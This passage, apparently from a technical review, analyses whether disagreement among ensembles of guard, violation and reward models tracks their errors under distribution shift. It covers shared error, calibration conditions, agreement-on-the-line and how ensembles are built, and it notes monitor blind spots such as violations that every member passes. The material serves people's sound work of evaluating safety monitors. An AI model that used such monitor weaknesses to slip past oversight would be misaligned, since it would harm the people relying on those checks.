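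Kohli's data also show that judges can all agree and still be wrong. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, about 0.01% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Effective size is a poor predictor of how often *every* member fails on the same input. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared how often all models were wrong on the same question with the rate implied by the correlations between pairs of models. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, the actual rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times the implied rate. In an ensemble of violation models, such a joint failure could be a violation that every member classifies as safe.

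A larger ensemble measures individual error more precisely, but that error then matters less to its verdicts. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, prove this for a simplified classifier that averages its members' raw scores. Some of its inputs are familiar, and others come from a shifted setting where individual errors are larger. The shared error varies equally in both. With more members, it becomes easier to recognise a shifted input from the spread of the scores. But averaging also removes more of the individual error, so knowing that the input is shifted says less about whether the verdict is wrong. Among inputs whose average score is equally far from zero, the probability of error differs between the two settings by at most

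$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{J s^2},$$

where $\tau_0^2$ and $\tau_1^2$ are the individual variances in the familiar and shifted settings and $s^2$ is the shared variance. If the individual standard deviation triples from 0.3 to 0.9 and the shared one is 0.5, this limit is 22 percentage points for three members and 2.2 for thirty. An alarm based on a large ensemble could therefore respond reliably to a shift that barely affects the ensemble's verdicts.

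### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

It might seem that a cleverer analysis of the scores could recover *c*. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any quantity *h* that varies from action to action and averages zero, add it to the true value, and subtract it from the shared error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad c' = c - h, \qquad r_j = q' + c' + u_j.$$

The scores and everything one can compute from them, including the disagreement and the correlations between members, are unchanged. But the error of the ensemble's average has changed by *h*.

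For example, suppose five violation models all score the novelist's lockpicking reply at 0.80. The reply could be dangerous and the models right, or it could be harmless and all five models could be reacting to the same keyword. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and a sixth model that reacts to the same keyword would not help to distinguish them.

Standard methods can also misattribute shared error to randomness in the data. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained ten networks on points from a curve, part of which was hard to learn although its data contained almost no noise. The networks all made similar errors on this part, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was high. Someone relying on these estimates would wrongly conclude that more data could not help. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an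 ensemble's epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for shared bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* similarly concludes that an ensemble's variance is a poor estimate of its total uncertainty when bias or noise causes most of the error.

### Measurements and assumptions that can reveal it

The most direct remedy is to compare some of the scores with human judgments. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, did this for six language models that simulated survey respondents in 12 countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance. For each answer to each question, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. This reduced the mean error in those five countries from 0.194 to 0.129. Disagreement among the models did not change,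 because the correction was the same for every model.

This remedy depends on the shared error carrying over to the new setting. The correction reduced the error by only 0.019 for the third of questions where the shared error varied most between the seven countries, compared with 0.123 for the third where it varied least. An operator who corrects a violation model with labels from before a shift faces the same limitation.

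Subtracting one estimate from another also cancels a constant shared error. Disagreement was therefore better at identifying bad estimates of the difference between two countries than bad estimates for a single country. Disagreement was higher for a bad estimate than for a good one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for single countries. For violation models, this suggests that disagreement may be a better guide to errors in the estimated change in a violation rate than to errors in its level, if the shared error is similar before and after the change.

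Logical structure can reveal some shared errors without any labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of language models opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, so the rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which both accept a false claim. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks like a correct pair of answers. One could similarly ask two guards whether a reply breaks a policy and whether it complies, but this check would not catch a guard that consistently treats "lockpick"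 as a violation.

Statistical assumptions can replace labels when estimating a model's error, but they may be wrong. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate error on new, unlabelled data if certain conditional independencies hold in both the old and the new data. Gorbett and colleagues note that methods that estimate error from agreement usually assume that models err independently once the true label is fixed, and that shared error breaks this assumption.

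*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for shared errors by modelling several hidden factors behind the scores of language-model judges. One factor is the true quality of a text, and others may be habits such as a preference for long answers. By default, the method treats the strongest common factor as quality, which would be wrong if that factor were a preference for certain keywords. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where this is a risk. CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. In Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems, it did no better than a plain average, although the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

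### When disagreement does track risk

Dividing the error variance of the ensemble mean by the expected disagreement gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar r - q)}{\mathbb{E}[D]} = \frac{Jk + 1}{J - 1}, \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

For a fixed number of members, the ratio of error variance to disagreement depends only on *k*, the ratio of shared to individual variance. If *k* stays the same when conditions change, the ensemble's error variance stays proportional to its disagreement. For ensemble A, *k* is 4 and the error variance is 5.25 times the disagreement. If a shift doubles both the shared and individual variances, the error variance doubles to 0.084 and the disagreement doubles to 0.016. If the shift triples only the shared variance, the error variance rises to 0.122 and the disagreement stays at 0.008.

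River forecasts show how far this relationship can change. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten networks to predict daily flow in 269 river basins in western Canada. At ordinary flows, the spread of the actual errors was about twice the ensemble's spread. On days when the flow exceeded everything in the training period, it was 18 times the ensemble's spread. Part of this increase comes from selecting days by their actual flow, which favours days when the networks predicted too little. Flow measurements are also less reliable in floods. When Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow instead, the ratio still rose from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to 4.3 in the highest. Across the whole test period, days with more disagreement still tended to have larger errors, so ranking days by disagreement did not reveal that the ensemble understated its errors more at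 high flows.

The relationship can also hold under one shift and fail under another. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), uncertainty estimates for models of atoms stayed close to the actual errors on new atomic systems, but not on energies beyond the training range. Recalibrating on familiar data raised the calibration error of the total uncertainty estimate for those energies, from 1.64 to 6.42 in one training set-up. An operator can measure *k* with labels before deployment, but needs new labels or one of the extra assumptions above to find out whether it has changed, because *k* contains the shared error, which the scores do not determine.

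## When disagreement equals the error rate

Disagreement stays proportional to an ensemble's error only while the ratio of shared to individual error stays constant. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the two are equal under a stricter condition. They also trained pairs of image classifiers on the same photographs, changing only the random starting point or the order of the data. On new, unlabelled photographs, the two classifiers disagreed about as often as each was wrong.

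The disagreement rate does not have to equal the error rate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on none of them, if they make the same mistakes, or on 20%, if they never err on the same input. These experiments did not include a violation model, but the proof covers any classifier, including one that predicts "violation" or "no violation".

### The proof for two verdicts

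Imagine an ensemble so large that every action has a precise *q*, the share of members that flag it as a violation. Two members drawn at random disagree if the first flags the action and the second passes it, or the reverse:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

The error rate requires an assumption. Take all the actions with the same *q* and suppose that a share *q* of them really are violations. An ensemble with this property at every *q* is *class-wise calibrated*. A random member passes a violation with probability 1 − *q* and flags a harmless action with probability *q*, so its expected error is

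$$P(\text{error}) = \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{misses}} + \underbrace{(1-q)q}_{\text{false alarms}} = 2q(1-q).$$

Disagreement equals the error rate of a randomly chosen member in each group, and therefore over all actions. At *q* = 0.9, both are 18%. The majority vote flags every action in that group and is wrong on only 10% of them, so for a calibrated ensemble, disagreement overstates the error of the vote.

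The assumption is hardest to meet when the members are unanimous, because calibration then requires every verdict to be right. Kohli's nine judges would not meet this requirement. Suppose all members correctly pass 9,800 of 10,000 actions and split evenly on the other 200, of which 100 are violations. Disagreement and error are both 1%. If a new kind of violation that every member passes replaces 100 of the 9,800 harmless actions, error doubles to 2% while disagreement stays at 1%.

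With only two possible verdicts, disagreement does guarantee a minimum error rate, even without calibration. Whenever two members disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is

$$e = \frac{D}{2} + B,$$

where *D* is the share of inputs on which they disagree and *B* the share on which both are wrong. A disagreement of 2% therefore means an average error of at least 1%. The error is 2% only if both members are also wrong together on another 1% of inputs, which their disagreement does not show.

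### How close the equality comes

Jiang and colleagues measured how the result depends on what makes the members differ. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The test images came from the same collections, so there was no distribution shift.

| What differs between members | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
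|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting point | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting point only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Networks trained on separate data disagreed slightly more often than they erred, while those trained on the same data disagreed less often, by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 9 on CIFAR-100. One would expect this if shared data leads to shared mistakes, though the difference is surprisingly small. A single pair of networks gave a rough estimate of the error rate, with a relative error of about 11% in one test. Averaging over four pairs reduced this to about 3%.

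For shifted data they used PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on all four. The networks in the next table were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so both members of a pair started with the same visual features. Their disagreement rate often matched their error rate more closely than it did for networks trained from scratch, although one might expect such similar networks to disagree too rarely.

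| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Photos | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Photos | Paintings | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Photos | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Cartoons | Cartoons | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Cartoons | Sketches | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| Sketches | Photos | 52.0% | 29.1% |

For networks trained on cartoons and tested on paintings, disagreement and error differed by only 0.2 points, with an error of 26%. Networks trained on photos and tested on sketches had a similar disagreement, about 25%, but an error of 72%. The photo-trained networks disagreed slightly less on sketches than on paintings, although they made more than twice as many errors on sketches. Disagreement was lower than the error in 11 of the 12 shifts with pretrained networks, so it usually made them look more accurate than they were.

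These results suggest that disagreement works better as an alarm than as an estimate of the error rate. The pretrained networks' disagreement rose in every shift except the one from paintings to photos, where their error did not rise either. However, these shifts were large, and most multiplied the error several times, whereas a monitor for violations may need to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

Correcting for the gap between disagreement and error before the shift does not make the estimate accurate. One method compared in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates the new error by adding the drop in the model's average confidence to its error on old, labelled data. The same correction can be applied to disagreement by adding its rise to the old error. For the networks trained on photos and tested on sketches, this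 gives 2.5% + (25.0% − 3.2%) = 24.3%, about a third of the true error.

### Why the premise needs labels

Jiang and colleagues' theorem allows the test data to differ from the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the test data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and with those labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the objection.

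The alternative is to assume that an ensemble calibrated on old data stays calibrated. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration on the images where the networks disagreed least, then added images in order of increasing disagreement. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The assumption is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an operator most needs an error estimate.

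Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed a particular measure of calibration error. This limit can be too loose to help. For pretrained networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons, the actual gap was 0.46 but the limit was 1.07, which is uninformative because a gap between two rates can never exceed 1.

Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof, which shows that disagreement between verdicts is the error rate that the ensemble itself predicts. If the ensemble's vote shares were the true probabilities, a random member would be right with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ and wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is again the disagreement rate. This rate combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the theorem also holds for a single calibrated model that outputs probabilities. This fits the finding of Abe and colleagues that disagreement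 added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

Earlier evidence also suggests that ensembles stay better calibrated than single models under shift, but not well enough to assume calibration. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues distorted test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of intensity in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Calibration worsened with every method as the shift grew. Ensembles of ten networks did best overall. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their median ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.127 for a single network and 0.049 for one with temperature scaling. But on a quarter of the corrupted test sets, the ensemble's ECE was 0.110 or more. Those ensembles averaged their members' probabilities, while the theorem concerns shares of votes. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, averaging probabilities gave better calibration than counting votes.

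Ensembles lost their calibration advantage on the task that most resembles violation detection. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement, which happened in about 25% of cases, and simulated shift by replacing some input categories at random. The median ECE was 0.100 for ensembles and 0.097 for a single model. The ensembles still ranked cases better at most levels of shift, so they were somewhat useful for deciding which cases to review.

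In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, the gap between error and disagreement stopped growing as disagreement rose, although calibration kept getting worse, so calibration alone does not explain the results. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and such a relationship could help an operator estimate error even when the two are not equal.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, developed an estimate from a related regularity. Earlier work had found that if one plots many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lie close to a line. Such a line would convert old accuracy into new accuracy, but fitting it takes labels from the new setting. Baek and colleagues found that *agreement* between pairs of neural networks often follows almost the same line:

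$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{old}}) + b.$$

Here Acc is one model's accuracy, and Agr is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the points fit a straight line better.

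The simplest version of the method measures how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the new data, which takes no labels. It fits *a* and *b* to these points, then uses the fitted values to convert each model's accuracy on old, labelled data into an estimate for the new data. A refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data, and needs at least three models. Saved copies from different stages of one training run can serve as the models, but the estimates then have somewhat larger errors.

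On satellite images from new years and regions, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, and the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. For a model with 60% accuracy on the old images, the agreement line predicts 54.8% accuracy on the new ones, and the accuracy line predicts 53.1%. Across all the models, the refined method was off by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 points for treating agreement as the accuracy, as the equality of disagreement and error suggests. Agreement-on-the-line does not require calibration and works for networks of different designs. However, Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks and have no proof of why they match.

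The method does badly on Camelyon17, a test in which models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with the same accuracy at the old hospitals differed widely at the new one. A straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. The refined method's average error rose to 5.5 points, still below the 6.8 points for plain agreement and the 11.9 for the best-known confidence-based method.

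An operator could have noticed this problem without labels, because the agreement points were scattered too. Plain disagreement gives no such warning when it stops matching the error. But the check works only if the agreement points stop falling on a line whenever the accuracy points do. This held in Baek and colleagues' tests but isn't guaranteed for a new shift.

Errors also matter more when violations are rare. An average error of 1.3 points is small for a model with an accuracy of 55%, but it is larger than the violation rate if 1% of actions are violations. The refined method's smallest average error on any of the ten datasets was 0.27 points, on images of cells. Even that would be large for an operator trying to tell a violation rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

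### Broader tests of label-free estimates

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy on each dataset, using rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7. The agreement method of Baek and colleagues was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Its correlation reached 0.991 on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruption.

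The results were much worse on the five datasets with only two classes, as a violation model has:

| Dataset | Task | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | 0.818 |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | 0.473 |
| CelebA | Is this person's hair blond? | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | Is this patient ill? | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | Does this tissue contain a tumour? | −0.637 |

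The method worked on one of these five datasets and on 19 of the other 24. The good result on toxic comments is the most relevant to guard models. The number of classes may not explain the difference between the two groups of datasets, however, because three of the five test models only on a subgroup that they handle badly. In the CelebA test, this subgroup is blond men, whom models tend to classify as not blond, with high confidence, when most blond people in the training data are women. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to such misleading associations. When they split another dataset into subgroups without such an association, the methods worked.

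A simple calculation suggests how the correlation between disagreement and error could even turn negative. The CheXpert test group consists entirely of ill women, so every error is a missed case. If two models each detect 10% of the cases independently, they agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them. If each detects 40%, they agree on only 52%, so the more accurate pair disagrees more. The same would happen with a new kind of violation that most ensemble members miss, so a fall in disagreement could mean that they were missing even more.

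These correlations are also measured across many models on one shifted dataset. That helps to choose the best model, but a monitor has to track one ensemble as conditions change. A method could rank the models correctly and still fail to show that all of them had become worse.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods for estimating a model's performance take all their evidence from that model, whose predictions become biased under shift. Its method adds evidence from a large pretrained model that generalizes better to new settings. For violation models, this would help only if the pretrained model did not make the same mistakes as the ensemble.

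*ODD* (2025) builds on a method that trains a second model to match the first on the old data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The resulting disagreement is an upper limit on the first model's error, assuming that the true rule differs from the first model no more than the second model does. Members of an ordinary ensemble may agree because they learned the same shortcut, whereas training the second model to disagree pushes it away from that shortcut. The estimate is cautious, so if violations are rare, a limit of several percent may be too high to be useful.

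Many label-free methods also assume covariate shift, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, and can fail under concept shift.

### From error rate to violation rate

Because errors can be misses or false alarms, an error rate only narrows the violation rate to a range. Let *f* be the share of actions that a violation model flags, *e* the share it judges wrongly, and *v* the share that are violations. With misses *M* and false alarms *A*, *e* = *M* + *A* and

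$$v = f - A + M = f + e - 2A.$$

The violation rate therefore lies between *f* − *e* and *f* + *e*. If a model flags 2% of actions and misjudges 1%, the violation rate is between 1% and 3%. When *e* is larger than *f*, the lower limit becomes *e* − *f*, because false alarms cannot outnumber flags.

An alarm can therefore correctly signal a rise in the model's error rate even when violations have not become more common. Suppose the model still flags 2% of actions after a shift, but its error rate rises from 1% to 2%. The violation rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 3% before the shift, and could be anywhere from 0% to 4% after it. Violations may have become more common, or they may have become rarer while more of the model's flags were wrong.

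The calibration that makes disagreement equal the error rate also makes disagreement unnecessary for estimating the violation rate. In the two-class proof, misses and false alarms both equal *q*(1 − *q*), so they cancel and *v* = *f*. The share of actions that an average member flags is therefore the violation rate. Disagreement is needed as a check only when calibration is in doubt, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that it equals the error rate.

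Disagreement can also equal the error rate by coincidence, without calibration. In an example adapted from Jiang and colleagues, members flag half of the actions with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.2. Violations make up 25% of the first half and none of the second. Disagreement and error are both 25%, but the average member flags 15% of actions, while only 12.5% of actions are violations.

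If *e* is known, reviewing the flagged actions can separate the two kinds of error. For example, if *f* = 2%, *e* = 1% and a reviewer finds that a quarter of the flags are false alarms, then *A* is 0.5%, misses are the other 0.5%, and the violation rate is 2%. If the reviewer finds no false alarms, all the errors are misses and the violation rate is 3%.

Any mistake in *e* carries over into this calculation. If disagreement is 1% but understates the error rate as badly as it did for the photo-trained networks on sketches, the true error rate is about 2.9%. With the same review result, misses would be 2.4% and the violation rate 3.9%, almost twice the estimate. The extra violations would all be ones the model had passed, so a review of flagged actions could not find them.

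## How the way an ensemble is built affects its disagreement

How closely an ensemble's disagreement follows its error depends on how much error its members share, which developers partly determine when they build the ensemble. Members that start from the same pretrained model may share its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence comes from reward models and from image and text classifiers, not from violation models. It is still relevant to guard models, because developers also make those by fine-tuning pretrained language models.

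### Sources of difference between members

To turn a language model into a reward model, developers usually replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a new layer that outputs a score. This new layer, called the *head*, starts with random weights. The table lists the main ways to make ensemble members differ.

| Source of difference | What varies | What members still share |
|---|---|---|
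| Random heads | Starting weights of the new last layer | Pretrained model and training data |
| Data order | Sequence of the training examples | Pretrained model and training data |
| Data subsets | Which examples each member learns from | Pretrained model and source of the labels |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra trainable weights | The pretrained model's own weights |
| Dropout | Which parts of one network are switched off for a prediction | All trained weights |
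| Separate pretraining | The pretrained model itself | Usually the fine-tuning data |

Ensemble members can give different scores and still prefer the same replies. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from one small language model, with the same data and settings. The ten models gave very different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. But training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so one model can score every reply five points higher than another without changing which replies it prefers. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that keeps each model's scores centred near zero. Without such a term, much of the spread may consist of arbitrary offsets. Scores can shift less in this way when a violation model learns from absolute labels, "violation" or "no violation".

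Developers can also set the amount of disagreement directly. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) warns that the members of its reward ensemble can collapse to nearly identical predictions. Its training method therefore penalises any gap between the average spread of their predictions and a chosen target, and resets members that perform poorly. The average spread then partly reflects the developer's target, so it cannot be used to estimate the error rate. Differences in spread between inputs may still help rank them.

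### Why fine-tuned members resemble one another

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) makes this point about BERT, an early language model from Google. Even when fine-tuned copies of BERT differ in their heads, data order and dropout, their weights stay close to the common starting point and their predictions remain similar. Adding a lot of noise to the weights makes the copies more diverse but less accurate.

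Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023). They fine-tuned several networks from one pretrained network, then blended the weights of two of them in varying proportions. Accuracy did not drop noticeably for any blend, so the networks lay in the same *basin*, a connected region of weights that all work well.

They then compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network with ensembles of five networks pretrained separately. On SUN-397, a dataset of scenes, the separately pretrained ensembles classified 64.7% of images correctly, compared with 62.2% for the others. On the easier CIFAR-10, the gap was only 0.2 points. Both kinds of ensemble drew on the same pool of five pretrained networks, so better individual members do not explain the gap. Averaging helps only if members make different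 errors, so the result suggests that separate pretraining makes errors more diverse. It does not show that members disagree more on the images the ensemble gets wrong.

Using higher learning rates from one starting point did not close the gap. The networks left the basin and lost the benefits of pretraining, and both they and their ensembles became less accurate. Varying the training method seems to work better. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the more two models' training methods differed, the less correlated their errors were.

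Rewarding members for disagreeing is risky too. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) explains that such a reward pushes predictions apart whether they are right or wrong. In simulations from *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), making members differ on accurate, confident predictions harmed the individual members faster than it increased their diversity. Most actions a violation model is given are plainly safe, so rewarding disagreement could mainly make members disagree about safe actions.

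### Disagreement as a guide to a reward model's errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether the disagreement of fine-tuned reward models shows where they are wrong. The models predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. Each member started from the same 417-million-parameter language model, with its own randomly initialized head. For each member, every training comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all, so each member learned from about half of the data. They then fine-tuned all the layers.

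The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving then tested the ensemble in *active learning*, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one on which the members disagreed most, up to 4,096 labels. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparisons with predictions closest to 50% did not help either. They suspect that people are often split on those comparisons, so another label adds little information.

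Active learning can fail even when disagreement is informative, for example because all comparisons are about equally useful. Gleave and Irving therefore created data with known label probabilities. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels at random from them. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and measured how far each prediction was from the oracle's.

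The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Giving members different data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles of thousands might be good enough, but this seems optimistic. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the variance measured from *J* members has a relative standard error of

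$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{J-1}},$$

which is 100% for three members and 22% for 42. Most of the measurement noise has therefore gone by 42 members, and adding more of the same kind does not reveal the error they share.

Calibration and disagreement are different properties, so an ensemble can be well calibrated even if its members disagree little. For example, five identical copies of a calibrated model have a calibrated average but never disagree. Conversely, an ensemble's disagreement might rank its errors perfectly while its average is overconfident on every input.

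A calibrated average probability is also not enough to meet Jiang and colleagues' condition for disagreement to equal error, because that condition concerns the members' votes. If five identical copies all give an action a 0.6 chance of being a violation, they all vote "violation" and never disagree. If that probability is right, they are wrong 40% of the time.

### Random heads and estimates of accuracy

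Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, obtained a more encouraging result with random heads. They used agreement-on-the-line, which estimates accuracy on new data from changes in how often models agree, and varied one source of difference between the models at a time. In the main image test, they kept the pretrained image model CLIP fixed, trained only the heads on CIFAR-10, and estimated the heads' accuracy on corrupted versions of the images.

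The table gives the average estimation error as a percentage of the true score. If the true accuracy is 60%, for example, an error of 14.6% is about 9 percentage points.

| What differs between members | Corrupted images, heads only | Corrupted images, all layers | Questions about Amazon reviews | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 29.4% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 70.0% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
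| Data subsets | 35.9% | 33.6% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

Random heads gave the smallest error in all four columns. Members that differed only in data order or subsets agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old, which made the accuracy estimates too high. Data order is the cleaner comparison because the members with different subsets each saw only 10% of the training data, which may partly explain their results.

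There were exceptions. With heads trained on a fixed GPT-2 model, data subsets had a slightly lower error than random heads on the sentence pairs (5.3% against 5.9%). All three sources worked for image networks trained from scratch. Random heads failed on some kinds of image noise, with an error of 66% on one kind. The agreement points were scattered, as on Camelyon17, so an operator would have had warning.

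Fine-tuned models from several pretrained families also followed a common line on language tasks. A collection of GPT, OPT and Llama models with random heads had an error of 2.9% on SNLI. It included much larger models than those in the test that had an error of 11.7%, so separate pretraining may not be the only reason for the lower error.

Guard models that give their verdict as the next word do not need a new head. In the closest test, Saxena and colleagues had GPT-2 generate answers to questions. They randomised the starting weights of its adapters instead of a head, and all three sources of difference worked. They attribute this to the huge number of possible answers, which gives ensemble members many ways to differ. A guard usually has only two answers, so the result may not apply to guards.

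Saxena and colleagues do not have a theory for why random heads matter so much, but the way a head learns suggests one. Suppose a head with weights *v* gives an input with features *z* the score $v \cdot z$. Ordinary gradient descent changes *v* only by adding multiples of the training features:

$$v_{\text{final}} = v_{\text{start}} + \sum_i a_i z_i.$$

Training barely changes the head in directions where the training features barely vary, so members keep most of their initial random differences there. A corrupted image may have features in those directions, and the members will then disagree. Members that started with the same head have no such differences. If this is right, disagreement between random heads measures how unfamiliar an input's features are. Unfamiliar inputs often cause errors, but every member could still miss a violation that looks familiar.

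### Why the two results differ

Gleave and Irving's ensemble members also had random heads, so random heads alone do not guarantee informative disagreement. One important difference is that Saxena and colleagues estimated accuracy over a whole dataset, while Gleave and Irving tried to identify which individual predictions were wrong. Suppose an ensemble's majority vote is wrong on 300 of 1,000 inputs and its members also disagree on 300. The disagreement rate equals the error rate, but if errors are equally common among agreements and disagreements, only 90 of the 300 disagreements are errors, about as many as a reviewer would find in 300 inputs chosen at random.

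Both results could therefore be true of the same ensemble. Computing both measures on one set of ensembles would test this explanation, but each paper reports only one measure.

Noisy labels explain less. People's preferences between summaries are hard to predict, and the reward models agreed with them on only about 62% of test comparisons. This could make active learning ineffective. But noise in individual test labels could not have lowered the correlation in the oracle test, which compared probabilities with probabilities. Noise in the training labels could still have contributed. Any two members shared about half of their training comparisons, so they would make the same errors if they learned from the same misleading labels.

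The task and the pretraining may matter as well. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, in which choosing comparisons by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks. They suspect that their own ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. This is plausible, but they did not test separately pretrained members, and they studied only summaries.

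In a newer experiment, described in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) gave the members more separate training data. They trained five preference models on data from different prompts, each with its own random initialisation, and compared the averaged verdicts with those of a language model serving as the oracle. Accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% on the tenth with the most. Disagreement was higher for an error than for a correct verdict 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

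Disagreement is moderately useful for choosing what to review. The overall error rate was 24.3%, and the tenth of cases with the most disagreement contained about 17% of all errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Some of this pattern may come from near-ties, because probabilities near 0.5 have more room to spread than those near 0 or 1.

Ensemble members built from the same pretrained model can still disagree more on clearly unfamiliar material. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained three reward models that differed in their heads and in the order of their data. The three disagreed much more on arithmetic, chosen to represent unfamiliar inputs, than on familiar material. On separate validation prompts, predictions were more accurate when disagreement was low. But arithmetic is very different from ordinary conversation, and a new kind of violation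 may be harder to distinguish from permitted behaviour.

### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty on the same data:

- **Separate heads:** 20 small networks share one fixed language model.
- **Adapters:** eight sets of adapter weights are trained on one language model.
- **Dropout:** one language model makes 20 predictions, each with different parts switched off.
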